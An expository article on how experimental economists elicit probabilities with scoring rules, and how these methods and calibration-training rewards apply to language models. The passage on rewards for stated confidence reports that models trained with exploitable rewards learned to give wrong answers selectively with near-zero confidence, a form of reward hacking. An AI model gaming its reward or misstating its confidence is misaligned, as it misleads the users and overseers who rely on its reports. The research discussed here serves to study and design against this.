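# Belief elicitation methods from experimental economics applied to language models

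## Why economists reward people for their probabilities, and what differs with a language model

Belief elicitation is the practice of finding out what probability someone gives to an event. Experimental economists usually reward subjects according to how their stated probabilities compare with what happens. They have developed several procedures for doing this and tested them on people, often students in university laboratories. Researchers now ask large language models for probabilities too, and some borrow the economists' procedures to do it.

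A *belief*, or credence, is the probability an agent assigns to an event, and a *report* is the probability the agent states when asked. Researchers can observe only the report, and if nothing depends on it, a subject loses nothing by misstating the belief. For example, a bored subject can answer 50% to every question, or a subject who wants to look decisive can answer 95%.

Observing people's choices can't fully replace asking them what they believe, because choices depend on both beliefs and preferences. Schotter and Trevino (2013), in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, illustrate this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Proposers with very different preferences and expectations can make the same offer. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*,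 point out that a high offer may come from generosity or from fear of a refusal. Measuring how likely the proposer thinks a refusal is would help to separate the two.

### Lotteries, utility and honest reports

Suppose an experimenter has two urns, labelled Red and Blue, and picks one at random, with a 0.8 chance of picking Red. The subject knows this chance and has to report how likely it is that the experimenter picked Red.

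Economists call a ticket that pays $10 if the urn is Red a *lottery*, meaning a set of prizes with a probability attached to each. If the probability of Red is 0.8, the ticket's expected value, or average payout over many repetitions, is 0.8 × $10 = $8. A risk-neutral person cares only about that average and would pay up to $8 for the ticket. A risk-averse person would pay less, because they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average.

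Expected utility theory is the standard model of such choices. It gives each amount of money x a utility u(x) and assumes that people choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. For a risk-averse person, u flattens as x grows. If u(x) = √x, for example, the ticket has an expected utility of 0.8 × √10 = √6.4, so this person would trade it for a sure $6.40. An experimenter who divided that price by the $10 prize would infer a belief of 64%, when it is actually 80%.

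Paying subjects for their reports does not by itself make the reports truthful. Suppose the experimenter pays ten cents for every percentage point that the subject placed on the urn that was actually chosen. A subject who believes that one urn has a probability of 0.8, and reports a probability of r for it, expects 8r + 2(1 − r) = 2 + 6r dollars, which is largest at r = 1. A risk-neutral subject who understands the offer will therefore report 100%, but might have truthfully reported 80% without payment.

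Economists call a procedure *incentive compatible* when reporting the true belief is the agent's best choice. Schlag and colleagues give the condition precisely. Write p for the belief, r for the report, and S(r, Red) and S(r, Blue) for what the subject receives in each case. The subject's expected utility is

p × u(S(r, Red)) + (1 − p) × u(S(r, Blue)).

The procedure is incentive compatible for a given set of utility functions if, for every u in the set and every p, this expression is highest only at r = p. A proper scoring rule, a payment formula whose expected value is highest when the report equals the belief, meets this condition for risk-neutral subjects but can fail for others. Schlag and colleagues also assume that the report does not influence the outcome. Someone must observe the outcome before the subject can be paid. Schotter and Trevino note that household surveys typically use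 no scoring rule, partly because they often ask about events years away.

### From betting odds to the laboratory

The idea of inferring a person's probability from a bet is older than experimental economics. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey presented "Truth and Probability" to the Moral Science Club at Cambridge in 1926, and it was published in 1931, after his death. It defined probability as degree of belief. According to Galavotti's *The notion of subjective probability*, only Émile Borel had anticipated this definition, in a 1924 book review. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined probability similarly in lectures in Paris in 1935. On this approach, if someone will pay at most $8 for the $10 ticket on Red, their degree of belief in Red is the price divided by the prize, or 0.8.

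De Finetti came to distrust the betting method, for reasons Berkovitz describes in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*. Utility need not be proportional to money, which is the problem with the $6.40 ticket. Betting against a bookmaker is also a game, in which an agent may gain by announcing odds other than the ones they believe. De Finetti therefore switched to a scoring method without a bookmaker. Berkovitz takes this as evidence that de Finetti saw a bet as a fallible way to measure a belief, rather than as the definition of the belief. However, Berkovitz adds that people may have no opinion about an event until somebody offers them a bet on it, and the offer then prompts the reasoning that produces the number.

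The scoring method came from meteorology. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a way to grade forecasts that would not encourage what he called "playing the system", predicting whatever would score well instead of what the forecaster expected. In Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, he proposed a score based on squared errors, which is now the basis of the quadratic scoring rule. Under this score, a forecaster who cannot tell which days are more likely to be rainy does best by always giving the usual local frequency of rain rather than feigning certainty. Brier offered no money, expecting that a little experience with the score would be enough to convince forecasters that bluffing did not help.

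In a 1971 paper, the American statistician Leonard Savage characterized the whole family of payment formulas under which a risk-neutral person does best by reporting their probabilities honestly. Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese commentary on the paper's closing section, traces it to at least ten years of discussion with de Finetti.

Laboratory economists took up these tools because an experiment can turn beliefs, which are unobservable, into data. They settled on asking for probabilities, which have a fixed scale and can be compared with actual frequencies and checked for consistency. They reward subjects to make them take the question seriously and answer it truthfully. Experimenters now often avoid showing subjects formulas. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy recommends eliciting the probability of an event with a list of choices between $10 if the event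 happens and $10 with a known chance that rises from row to row.

### Why experimenters announce the answer

Any of these procedures is difficult to test because experimenters cannot observe a belief and therefore cannot tell whether a report matches it. They get around this with an *induced probability*, a chance that they fix and announce, so that they know what a truthful report would be.

The urn example comes from an experiment of this type. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, recruited 299 undergraduates in Pittsburgh and showed them two urns of five balls each, with more red balls in the Red Urn than in the Blue. In each round, the computer selected the Red Urn with an announced chance of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8. Subjects answered on a slider from 0 to 100%, with an $8 prize at stake. They made their first guess knowing only the announced chance, and two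 more after seeing balls drawn from the selected urn.

The first guess is the cleaner test because it requires no arithmetic. If a subject understands and accepts the announced 80% chance of Red but reports 70%, the gap comes from how they report their belief. Once a ball has been drawn, the right answer requires Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose three of the five balls in the Red Urn are red, and two of the five in the Blue Urn. Drawing a red ball would then raise the chance of Red from 0.8 to (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4), or about 0.86. A subject who still reports 80% may be misstating their belief or may have miscalculated.

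This clarity requires a very simple task. The task can show whether a reward distorts a report, but not how people form beliefs when they aren't told the probability. This limitation is greater with a language model, which can produce "80" by copying a figure from the question.

### What a language model is, for this purpose

A language model extends the text it is given one *token* at a time. Tokens are words, pieces of words or digits. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The same urn question can therefore get the answer "80" on one run and "75" on another.

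A model's *context window* is the text available to it when it produces an answer: the question, any instructions from the developer or researcher, the conversation so far and whatever the model has already written. Two windows share no text, so a researcher can ask for a probability in one and a decision in another without the first answer affecting the second. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. It can't be used with people, because they remember the earlier question.

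Many models also have a *reasoning mode*, in which they write intermediate steps before the final answer. Those steps become part of the text that shapes the answer, so a model can work through Bayes' rule before reporting a probability. This makes the reasoning setting part of the experiment. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, lists its subjects as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on high, GPT-5.5 on medium, and Qwen 3.6 with thinking switched off. Berkovitz's complication also applies here, since the reported probability may not have existed in any usable sense before the model wrote out the steps.

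Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Later they train it with rewards. The model writes answers, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of answers become more likely.

Yamin and colleagues call even defining a language model's beliefs "highly nontrivial". They ask the narrower question of whether a model acts *as if* it held the probability it reports. A model's "80%" could be text unconnected to anything else the model does, and they warn that later training could teach a model to state distorted probabilities.

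### The number on the page and the probability of the next token

A person reports one probability of Red, but at least two quantities that look like this probability can be read from a language model, and they are easy to confuse.

A researcher can get two kinds of probability from a language model. The first is the number the model writes, such as "80%", which is a report in the economists' sense. The second is the probability the model gives to a token. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) writes it as p(w_t | w_<t, x), the probability of token w_t given the tokens written before it and the input x, which includes the instructions and the conversation history. If the question is "Which urn is it?", a researcher can look up the probability of the token "Red". But this is the probability that the model *answers* "Red", which can differ from the probability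 that the urn is Red. If the chance of Red is 0.8, a model that always names the likelier urn would give the token a probability near 1.

The model writes its number digit by digit, and each digit has its own token probability. Because models tend to write the same few values, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses these probabilities to get a finer estimate than the written number, averaging over the digits the model might have written in each position. Suppose the tens digit is 8 with probability 0.7 and 7 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is 0 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4. The estimate is 10 × (0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 7) + 0.4 × 5 = 79. As the paper acknowledges, this is an approximation, because the second digit depends on the first.

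A model's stated confidence in an answer appears to agree only weakly with the token probabilities of that answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared the two and found that token probabilities accounted for 4.9% of the variation in stated confidence within a run, a correlation of 0.23. Which of them is the better guide remains open. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that reached different conclusions, and finds that the result can depend on how one measures, even when the answers stay the same. Researchers who elicit beliefs from a model therefore have to specify which number they mean. The economists' procedures apply most directly to stated confidence, because a subject can choose that number.

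### Three meanings of "paying" a model

A student in the urn experiment leaves with cash. For a language model, "payment" could refer to three quite different arrangements.

The simplest way to offer a language model a reward is to describe one in the prompt. The researcher writes that the model will earn points or dollars according to some rule, then asks for the chance of Red. The researcher doesn't have to deliver the reward afterwards. The description is more text in the context window, and it may alter the answer as any other text might. A model that can read the rule is not necessarily motivated by the points. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* obtains one of its two measures of belief this way, from a prompt containing a proper scoring rule, and infers the other from the model's decisions. Yamin and colleagues think it is difficult to give a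 model a credible incentive in a simulation and hard to justify assuming any particular utility function for it, so they leave the utility function open.

A developer can also use a scoring rule in training, by having the model answer many questions with known outcomes, grading each report, and adjusting the network towards reports that score well. If Red turns up in 80% of the cases that look alike to the model, a proper scoring rule gives the best average score to a report of 80%. After training, the model gets no reward for its answers, but the earlier scores have shaped how it answers. This is closer to the situation of Brier's forecasters, who were meant to learn from months of scores, than to that of the student with the $8 prize. The first stage of training already uses a proper scoring rule, the logarithmic rule, because it usually penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of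 the probability it gave to the token that came next. But it scores predictions about text, and "Red" as the next word in a document is a different event from Red as the urn in the experimenter's hand.

The remaining possibility is to reward the model with a resource it can use within a task. Models that carry out long assignments often work under limits on searches, computing time or the amount of text they may write. A researcher could let the report on the urn, together with the outcome, determine how many searches the model gets for the rest of its assignment. Unlike points in a prompt, the searches are real, and the software enforces the limit. Their value depends on the work that remains. If the assignment needs five searches, a model trying to finish it would prefer a certain five to an even chance of none or ten, because the fifth may decide whether it succeeds and a sixth adds nothing.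 Economists would call such a model risk averse about searches, and a rule that is incentive compatible only for risk-neutral subjects could lead it to give a false report.

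## The quadratic scoring rule

The quadratic scoring rule turns Brier's squared error into a payment. In the urn experiment, a subject who reports a probability of r for Red receives

S(r, Red) = 1 − (1 − r)² if the urn is Red, and

S(r, Blue) = 1 − r² if it is Blue.

If one unit is worth $10, a report of 80% pays $9.60 when the urn is Red and $3.60 when it is Blue. A report of 100% pays $10 or nothing, and a report of 50% pays $7.50 either way.

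### Why the truthful report is best, and by how little

A subject with belief p expects

p × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − r²] = 1 − p + 2pr − r².

The slope of this expression in r is 2p − 2r. It is positive while the report is below the belief and negative once the report is above it, so the expected payment peaks at r = p. Rearranging the terms gives

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The subject controls only the last term, so a false report lowers the expected score by the squared distance between report and belief. In the lecture slides *07 Beliefs*, Healy calls a rule *strictly* proper when the truth is the only best report, as it is here. A flat fee of $10 is proper in a weaker sense, because a truthful report earns the same as any other.

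Misreporting lowers the expected score by the squared distance between the report and the subject's belief, so small errors lose little. At p = 0.8, the truthful report has an expected value of 0.84, or $8.40. A report of 0.7 has an expected value of 0.83, which is ten cents less. Even a report of 0.5, which carries no information about the urn, earns $7.50, or 89% of the maximum expected payoff. A subject who finds it tiresome to think about the number therefore has little incentive to do so.

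Experimenters could raise the prize to make errors more expensive, but Armantier and Treich (2010), who combined theory with an experiment, found that higher payments can bias the reports.

### What risk aversion does to the report

The derivation above assumes a risk-neutral subject. For a subject with utility function u, setting the slope of expected utility to zero gives

r / (1 − r) = [p / (1 − p)] × [u′(S(r, Red)) / u′(S(r, Blue))],

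where u′ is the extra utility from a little more money. The left side is the odds the subject reports, and the first factor on the right is the odds the subject believes. For a risk-neutral subject, the second factor is 1 and the two odds agree. A risk-averse subject values extra money less when the payment is already high. If they think Red is likelier, their payment is higher under Red, so the second factor falls below 1 and the reported odds shrink towards even.

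Take u(x) = √x and p = 0.8, the person who would sell the $10 ticket on Red for $6.40. The second factor becomes √(S(r, Blue) / S(r, Red)), and the condition can be written as

16(1 − r)³(1 + r) = r³(2 − r).

The solution is r ≈ 0.737, so this person reports about 74%, which turns believed odds of 4 to 1 into reported odds of 2.8 to 1. Compared with the truthful report, the payment falls from $9.60 to $9.31 if the urn is Red and rises from $3.60 to $4.57 if it is Blue. The shaded report works like insurance, giving up 29 cents in the likely case to gain 97 cents in the unlikely one. The change is worth only about as much to this person as a guaranteed six cents, but it makes the experimenter's measurement wrong by six percentage points.

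### Reports from people

In *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) used the quadratic rule to score 93 subjects' reports of known chances between 5% and 100%. Truthful subjects would have answered 50% in 5% of cases, but the subjects gave that answer in 15.3%. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) found that reports were less accurate under the quadratic rule than under the binarized rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize.

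Risk aversion explains why reports move towards 50%, but not why so many land exactly on it. With a smooth utility function, 50% is the best report only for someone who believes 50%. *Loss aversion*, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, can explain the cluster at 50%. A subject who reports 50% is sure of $7.50. Moving to 51% adds about ten cents if the urn is Red and takes away about ten cents if it is Blue. If losses count twice as much as gains, and the subject treats the sure $7.50 as the starting point, the move is worthwhile only if p > 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3. The same reasoning applies to moving below 50%, so this subject reports 50% for every belief between one third and two thirds.

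Students in Amsterdam behaved much like this. When the known chance was 45% or 55%, those facing the standard quadratic rule reported exactly 50% in 62% of cases. Another group used a payment table with smaller losses, and its average reports almost matched the true chances.

### Measuring the distortion and removing it

Offerman and colleagues leave the payments unchanged and correct the reports afterwards. Each subject first reports on a series of events with known chances, under the same quadratic rule used later. The experimenter then asks about the event of interest and looks up which known chance produced the same report. The square-root subject reports 74% when the chance is 80%, so a later report of 74% about an election would be corrected to 80%.

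The experimenter doesn't need to know why subjects shade their reports, so the method doesn't depend on expected utility theory. Offerman and colleagues present this as its main advantage. The method requires subjects to give a different report for each probability. If a subject answers 50% for everything between one third and two thirds, the experimenter can't tell which probability in that range they believed. The method is also laborious because each person must answer enough practice questions to trace the whole curve. Finally, it assumes that people treat a bet on the election like a bet on an urn with known contents. If they dislike bets with unknown chances, that dislike still affects the corrected number.

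A researcher can easily ask a language model hundreds of calibration questions, each in a separate context window. Because sampling makes the answers vary, the researcher should repeat the question for each known probability many times, with the same model version, prompt wording and reasoning setting as the question of interest.

The harder requirement is that the model treat known chances and real uncertainty the same way. A model told that the chance of Red is 80% can copy the figure. Its curve would then look straight, and the correction would change nothing, even if the model shaded every report about an election. Describing the contents of an urn instead of stating the chance would prevent copying, but it would add a calculation that the model might get wrong. The researcher would also have to show that a curve measured on urns holds for elections, for example by comparing corrected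 reports on many resolved questions with how often the events happened.

### The rule as a training reward

When a developer trains a model with the quadratic rule, the algorithm adjusts the model to raise its average score, as a risk-neutral subject would. This removes the problem of human attitudes to risk. The score is still flat near the true probability, but this matters less in training. Suppose two versions of a model report 0.7 and 0.8 for events with a true chance of 0.8. On a single event, the 0.8 report scores 0.05 more than the 0.7 report if the event happens and 0.15 less if it doesn't, for an average gain of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.08. It takes about 64 events for the average gain to equal its own standard error. A training run can use thousands of events, while a student in a laboratory rarely sees as many as 64.

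Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the rule to train a model to state how likely its own answer was to be correct. Developers often train models to reason by giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under that reward a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and overconfidence costs nothing. Damani and colleagues subtracted a Brier penalty. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

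c − (r − c)².

The model now chooses both its answer and its reported confidence, so it can influence the event it is reporting on. Schlag and colleagues guard against a similar problem by requiring that the report not affect the outcome. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence in it.

The point for correctness removes this incentive. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports confidence r, the expected reward is 2pr − r². This is highest at r = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving its most likely answer and reporting its confidence truthfully.

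The same construction fails with the logarithmic score, which is why Damani and colleagues prefer the Brier score. With one point for correctness and a truthful report, the expected reward becomes

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

A best guess with a 20% chance of being correct has an expected score of about −0.30, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 0. Under this formula, the wrong answer scores higher on average whenever the best guess has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for correctness narrows this range but never eliminates it, because the logarithmic penalty for being right at very low confidence has no limit.

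Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found the condition that separates safe rewards from exploitable ones. A safe reward must be proper, and when confidence is close to zero, it must be at least as high for a right answer as for a wrong one. The Brier score can fail this condition too. If its penalty counts double, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence beats any best guess with less than an even chance of being right. An unlimited penalty is acceptable if it falls only on confident errors, as with a reward of r for a correct answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one, where r is the stated confidence. In their experiments, models trained with exploitable rewards learned to give wrong answers selectively.

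*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward as Damani and colleagues by averaging over users who differ in how sure they want a model to be before it answers. The quadratic rule can therefore be seen as a series of choices between answering and abstaining, an idea that price lists make explicit.

### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Their main measure was *calibration error*. To calculate it, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence, found the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged the gaps.

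On questions of this kind, the model trained only for correctness had a calibration error of 0.37, and the model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.03. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, the errors were 0.46 and 0.21, compared with 0.40 before this training. Training for correctness alone therefore made calibration worse on unfamiliar material, and adding the Brier term improved it, though an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still large.

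The reward affected the model's error more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty did. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the researchers removed this analysis from the Brier-trained model, its error rose only to 0.09.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the squared error to token probabilities instead. The method computes the squared error for each confidence value from 0 to 100, then averages these errors, weighting each by the probability the model gives that value. The average is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the value nearest its true chance of being correct. A perfectly trained model would therefore write the same number every time for a given question, and the spread of its token probabilities would no longer show how unsure it was about that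 number. On questions like those used in training, the method cut calibration error from 0.48 to 0.04 for one Llama model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a Qwen model.

### Five proper rules, five forecasters

All strictly proper rules have the same best report, so in theory a developer could use any of them to train a forecaster. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026). They wrote 8,041 yes-or-no questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether a candidate would win a runoff. They used 7,076 for training and 965 for testing. The model saw only information from before a cutoff date, reasoned in writing and gave a probability. Since the model couldn't affect the news, they needed no extra reward for correctness.

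They trained five copies, changing only the reward. The five rewards were the logarithmic, Brier, and spherical scores and two rules from the beta family. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(r² + (1 − r)²). The beta rules use penalties similar to squared error but weight them unequally. Beta(2,8) puts more weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts more on probabilities near 50%.

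The rules could still produce different models because training is finite. For each question, the model wrote eight forecasts, and the algorithm made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The size of each update depends on the differences between scores, which vary by rule. If an event happens, a forecast of 10% beats one of 2% by 1.61 under the logarithmic score, while 58% beats 50% by only 0.15, a ratio of about eleven to one. Under the Brier score, the differences are 0.150 and 0.074, or about two to one. The logarithmic reward therefore concentrates learning on forecasts that were nearly certain and wrong.

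The table gives the results on the test questions, pooling five forecasts per question. Ranking is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't. The last three columns use a statistical model to split the improvement over the untrained model into bias, information and noise, each as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score. Bias is error in the average level of the forecasts, information is variation that tracks the outcomes, and noise is variation that doesn't. A positive number means that the change in that component improved the score.

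| Training reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Ranking (higher is better) | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | −0.513 | 0.741 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | −0.519 | 0.751 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | −0.527 | 0.735 | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
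| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | −0.522 | 0.737 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | −0.554 | 0.737 | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |
| Untrained | 0.186 | 0.110 | −0.559 | 0.725 | | | |

For comparison, a forecaster who always gave 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would have a Brier score of 0.204. Training with any of the five rewards improved the model's Brier score by a statistically significant amount. The logarithmic and Brier versions tied on that score, but the logarithmic version was less noisy and the Brier version was better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. A user who acts on single forecasts might therefore prefer the logarithmic version, while one who wants to rank risks might prefer the Brier version.

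Training is partly random, so Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs three times each. The small differences in overall accuracy were not reliable. The logarithmic versions now had a slightly better average Brier score, and average ranking was identical. The logarithmic versions still had the lower average calibration error, 0.043 against 0.066, although the worst of them had a higher error than the best Brier version. The difference in error structure remained, with more information under the Brier reward and less bias and noise under the logarithmic one.

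The other three rules had only one run each, so their places in the table are less certain. The study used one model and one set of questions, and the researchers did not tune the training settings for each rule. Answer length also ranged from about 360 tokens under the spherical reward to about 2,700 under Beta(8,8), so some of the differences in results may come from the amount of reasoning.

Tan and colleagues found a related effect when they designed proper rewards that penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. The models tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty. The quadratic rule favors neither direction, since (r − p)² is the same for reports equally far above and below the belief.

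### Reading out a belief or learning a skill

An economist who pays a subject using the quadratic rule hopes to learn a belief the subject already holds. Training could similarly make a language model's written number follow an estimate already inside the model, but it could also teach the model to make a new estimate.

Several studies favour the first account. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models state poorly calibrated confidences because they fail to use internal signals of their own accuracy. Reading such a signal from the network's internal activity and steering the written number to match it improved calibration four- to sevenfold. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) finds that calibration training mainly affects the network's late layers, where an existing signal becomes a written confidence. In *Can an Agent Learn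 to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training made agents better at predicting which tasks they would complete, but not clearly better at predicting which attempts at the same task would succeed. One explanation is that training refined a ranking of tasks that the agents already had and let them express it sooner.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, found evidence for both accounts. They used squared error to train ten models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy on new topics rose from 0.04 to 0.73. The predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions they tracked *consistency*, meaning how strongly the model favoured one option, whether or not it was correct. For one model trained on medical questions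 and tested on new medical topics, predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model therefore predicted high accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option.

Consistency is closer than accuracy to what economists mean by a belief. A person who is sure of something false and reports 95% has reported truthfully, and no elicitation procedure should change that report. Training on outcomes creates pressure to change it, because the score depends on whether the answer was right. Yax and colleagues found that models learned to track consistency early and that this carried over to other subjects, as one would expect if they were reading out existing beliefs. The models learned to track accuracy later, and this did not carry over, which looks more like learning where their firm opinions tend to be wrong. The predictions came from an added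 output that reads the network's internal activity, and the trained networks could no longer answer the questions, so the result may not fully apply to confidences that a model writes after reasoning.

Turtel and colleagues' forecasters also seem to have learned something new. Correcting bias contributed more than information under four of the five rewards and about as much under Beta(8,8), and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. Only 27% of the training events happened, so the models may have learned that such events usually don't happen. That is useful knowledge, but a researcher who wanted to know what the original model believed would be measuring something the training had added.

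## The binarized scoring rule and the tests of its incentives

The quadratic rule gives risk-averse people a reason to misreport their beliefs because the amount of money it pays depends on the size of their error. The binarized scoring rule keeps the squared error but uses it to set the chance of winning one fixed prize. Franklin Allen proposed a special case in 1987. Hossain and Okui gave the general version in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), and it quickly became many experimenters' preferred method.

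In the urn experiment, the rule works as follows:

1. The subject reports a probability of r for Red.
2. The computer reveals the urn. The squared error is (1 − r)² if it is Red and r² if it is Blue.
3. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, regardless of the urn and the report.
4. The subject wins $8 if the error is smaller than the random number, and nothing otherwise.

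The random number exceeds an error of e with probability 1 − e. A subject who reports r therefore wins with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the urn is Red and 1 − r² if it is Blue. These are the payments of the quadratic rule, read as probabilities. A subject who reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning under Red and a 36% chance under Blue. If the chance of Red is 0.8, the overall chance of winning is 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 36% = 84%. Reporting 70% gives chances of 91% and 51%, or 83% overall.

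### Why risk attitude drops out

Write W for the overall chance of winning. As with the quadratic rule, W = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)², which is highest when the report r equals the belief p. The subject's expected utility is

W × u($8) + (1 − W) × u($0) = u($0) + W × [u($8) − u($0)].

For anyone who prefers $8 to nothing, the number in the square brackets is positive, so expected utility rises with W and the truthful report is best. The shape of the utility function between $0 and $8 doesn't matter, because the rule never pays an amount in that range. When the chance is 80%, the person with square-root utility reports 74% under the quadratic rule but does best by reporting 80% under this one.

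The argument holds for anyone who always prefers a higher chance of the better prize, even if they don't follow expected utility theory. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2010), an earlier version of Hossain and Okui's paper, extends the proof to prospect theory, a model in which people distort probabilities and judge outcomes as gains or losses. The extension also requires that losing pay nothing or carry a penalty, so experimenters should avoid consolation prizes.

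*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that the rule also assumes the prize is equally valuable whichever way the event turns out. Suppose a farmer thinks rain has an 80% chance, and an $8 prize would be worth twice as much to the farmer if it didn't rain. The farmer's best report is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 2 × 0.2), or 67%. Hossain and Okui acknowledge this limit and cite a proof that no scoring rule can overcome it unless the experimenter fully knows the subject's utility function.

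Subjects must also combine the two chances of winning, 96% and 36%, into one overall chance of 84%. Economists call a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries a *compound lottery*, and people often handle these badly. In a 1999 experiment that Hossain and Okui discuss, Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink found that people behaved less risk-neutrally when paid in lottery tickets than when paid in money.

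### The case for the rule

Hossain and Okui tested their rule on 153 students at Hokkaido University. The students saw the contents of an urn with 100 balls and reported the chance of drawing a given color. After ten unpaid practice rounds with both rules, they played one paid round under each. The root-mean-square error was 10.3 percentage points under the binarized rule and 13.0 under the quadratic rule. More risk-averse students gave reports closer to 50% under the quadratic rule, but Hossain and Okui found no such effect under the binarized one, as the theory predicts.

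They discarded about a tenth of the reports as missing or abnormal, though they found no sign that either rule produced more of them than the other. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, discarded none. They also tested each rule on a separate group of 60 people in Melbourne, so that subjects couldn't guess that the experiment was a comparison. When the known chance was not 50%, risk-averse subjects were off by an average of 9 points under the binarized rule and 15 under the quadratic rule. The other subjects did about equally well under both.

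The binarized rule has a smaller advantage when eliciting a mean instead of a probability. Hossain and Okui asked 62 students in Hong Kong to estimate a company's earnings from ten forecasts, and the two rules performed equally well. Theory predicts this, because a risk-averse person has no reason to shift an estimate up or down when errors in either direction are equally likely.

### Showing people the incentives

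The quadratic rule is easy to improve on. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the binarized rule's incentives make people more truthful at all. They used the two-urn task described earlier, with announced chances between 0.2 and 0.8. Five groups of about 60 students each played the same ten rounds under the same rule for the same $8 prize, and only the information about the incentives differed between groups.

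All the students read that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the largest chance of winning. One group learned nothing more about the payment rule. These students could ask for the details after the experiment, and only one of the 60 did.

A second group received full information. As they moved the slider, the screen showed the chance of winning if the urn was Red and if it was Blue, and after each round they saw the chance of winning they had earned. A third group also had a calculator. Students typed in the probability they believed, and it showed their overall chance of winning for every possible report.

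A fourth group read a description of the rule without figures for the chances of winning. It uses two random numbers between 0 and 1 instead of squared errors. If the urn is Red, the student wins when the report is above the smaller number. If it is Blue, the student wins when the report is below the larger one. A student who reports r loses under Red only if both numbers exceed r, which happens with probability (1 − r)², so the chances of winning are the same as before.

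The fifth group began with as little information as the first. But after each round, these students saw the chance of winning that their reports had earned, so they learned the incentives gradually.

The table shows the percentage of first guesses that were false reports, meaning they differed from the announced chance. The last two columns cover only announced chances other than 50%. They separate false reports that moved toward 50% from those that moved toward the nearer extreme, 0 or 100%. The remaining false reports were on the opposite side of 50% from the announced chance.

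| Information about the incentives | All chances | Chance of 50% | Other chances | Toward 50% | Toward nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 | 28.3 | 17.2 |
| Full, with calculator | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 | 16.9 | 16.4 |
| Description without figures | 24.5 | 19.6 | 27.8 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| None | 21.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| Gradual feedback, rounds 1–2 | 21.7 | 23.6 | 20.0 | 3.1 | 15.4 |
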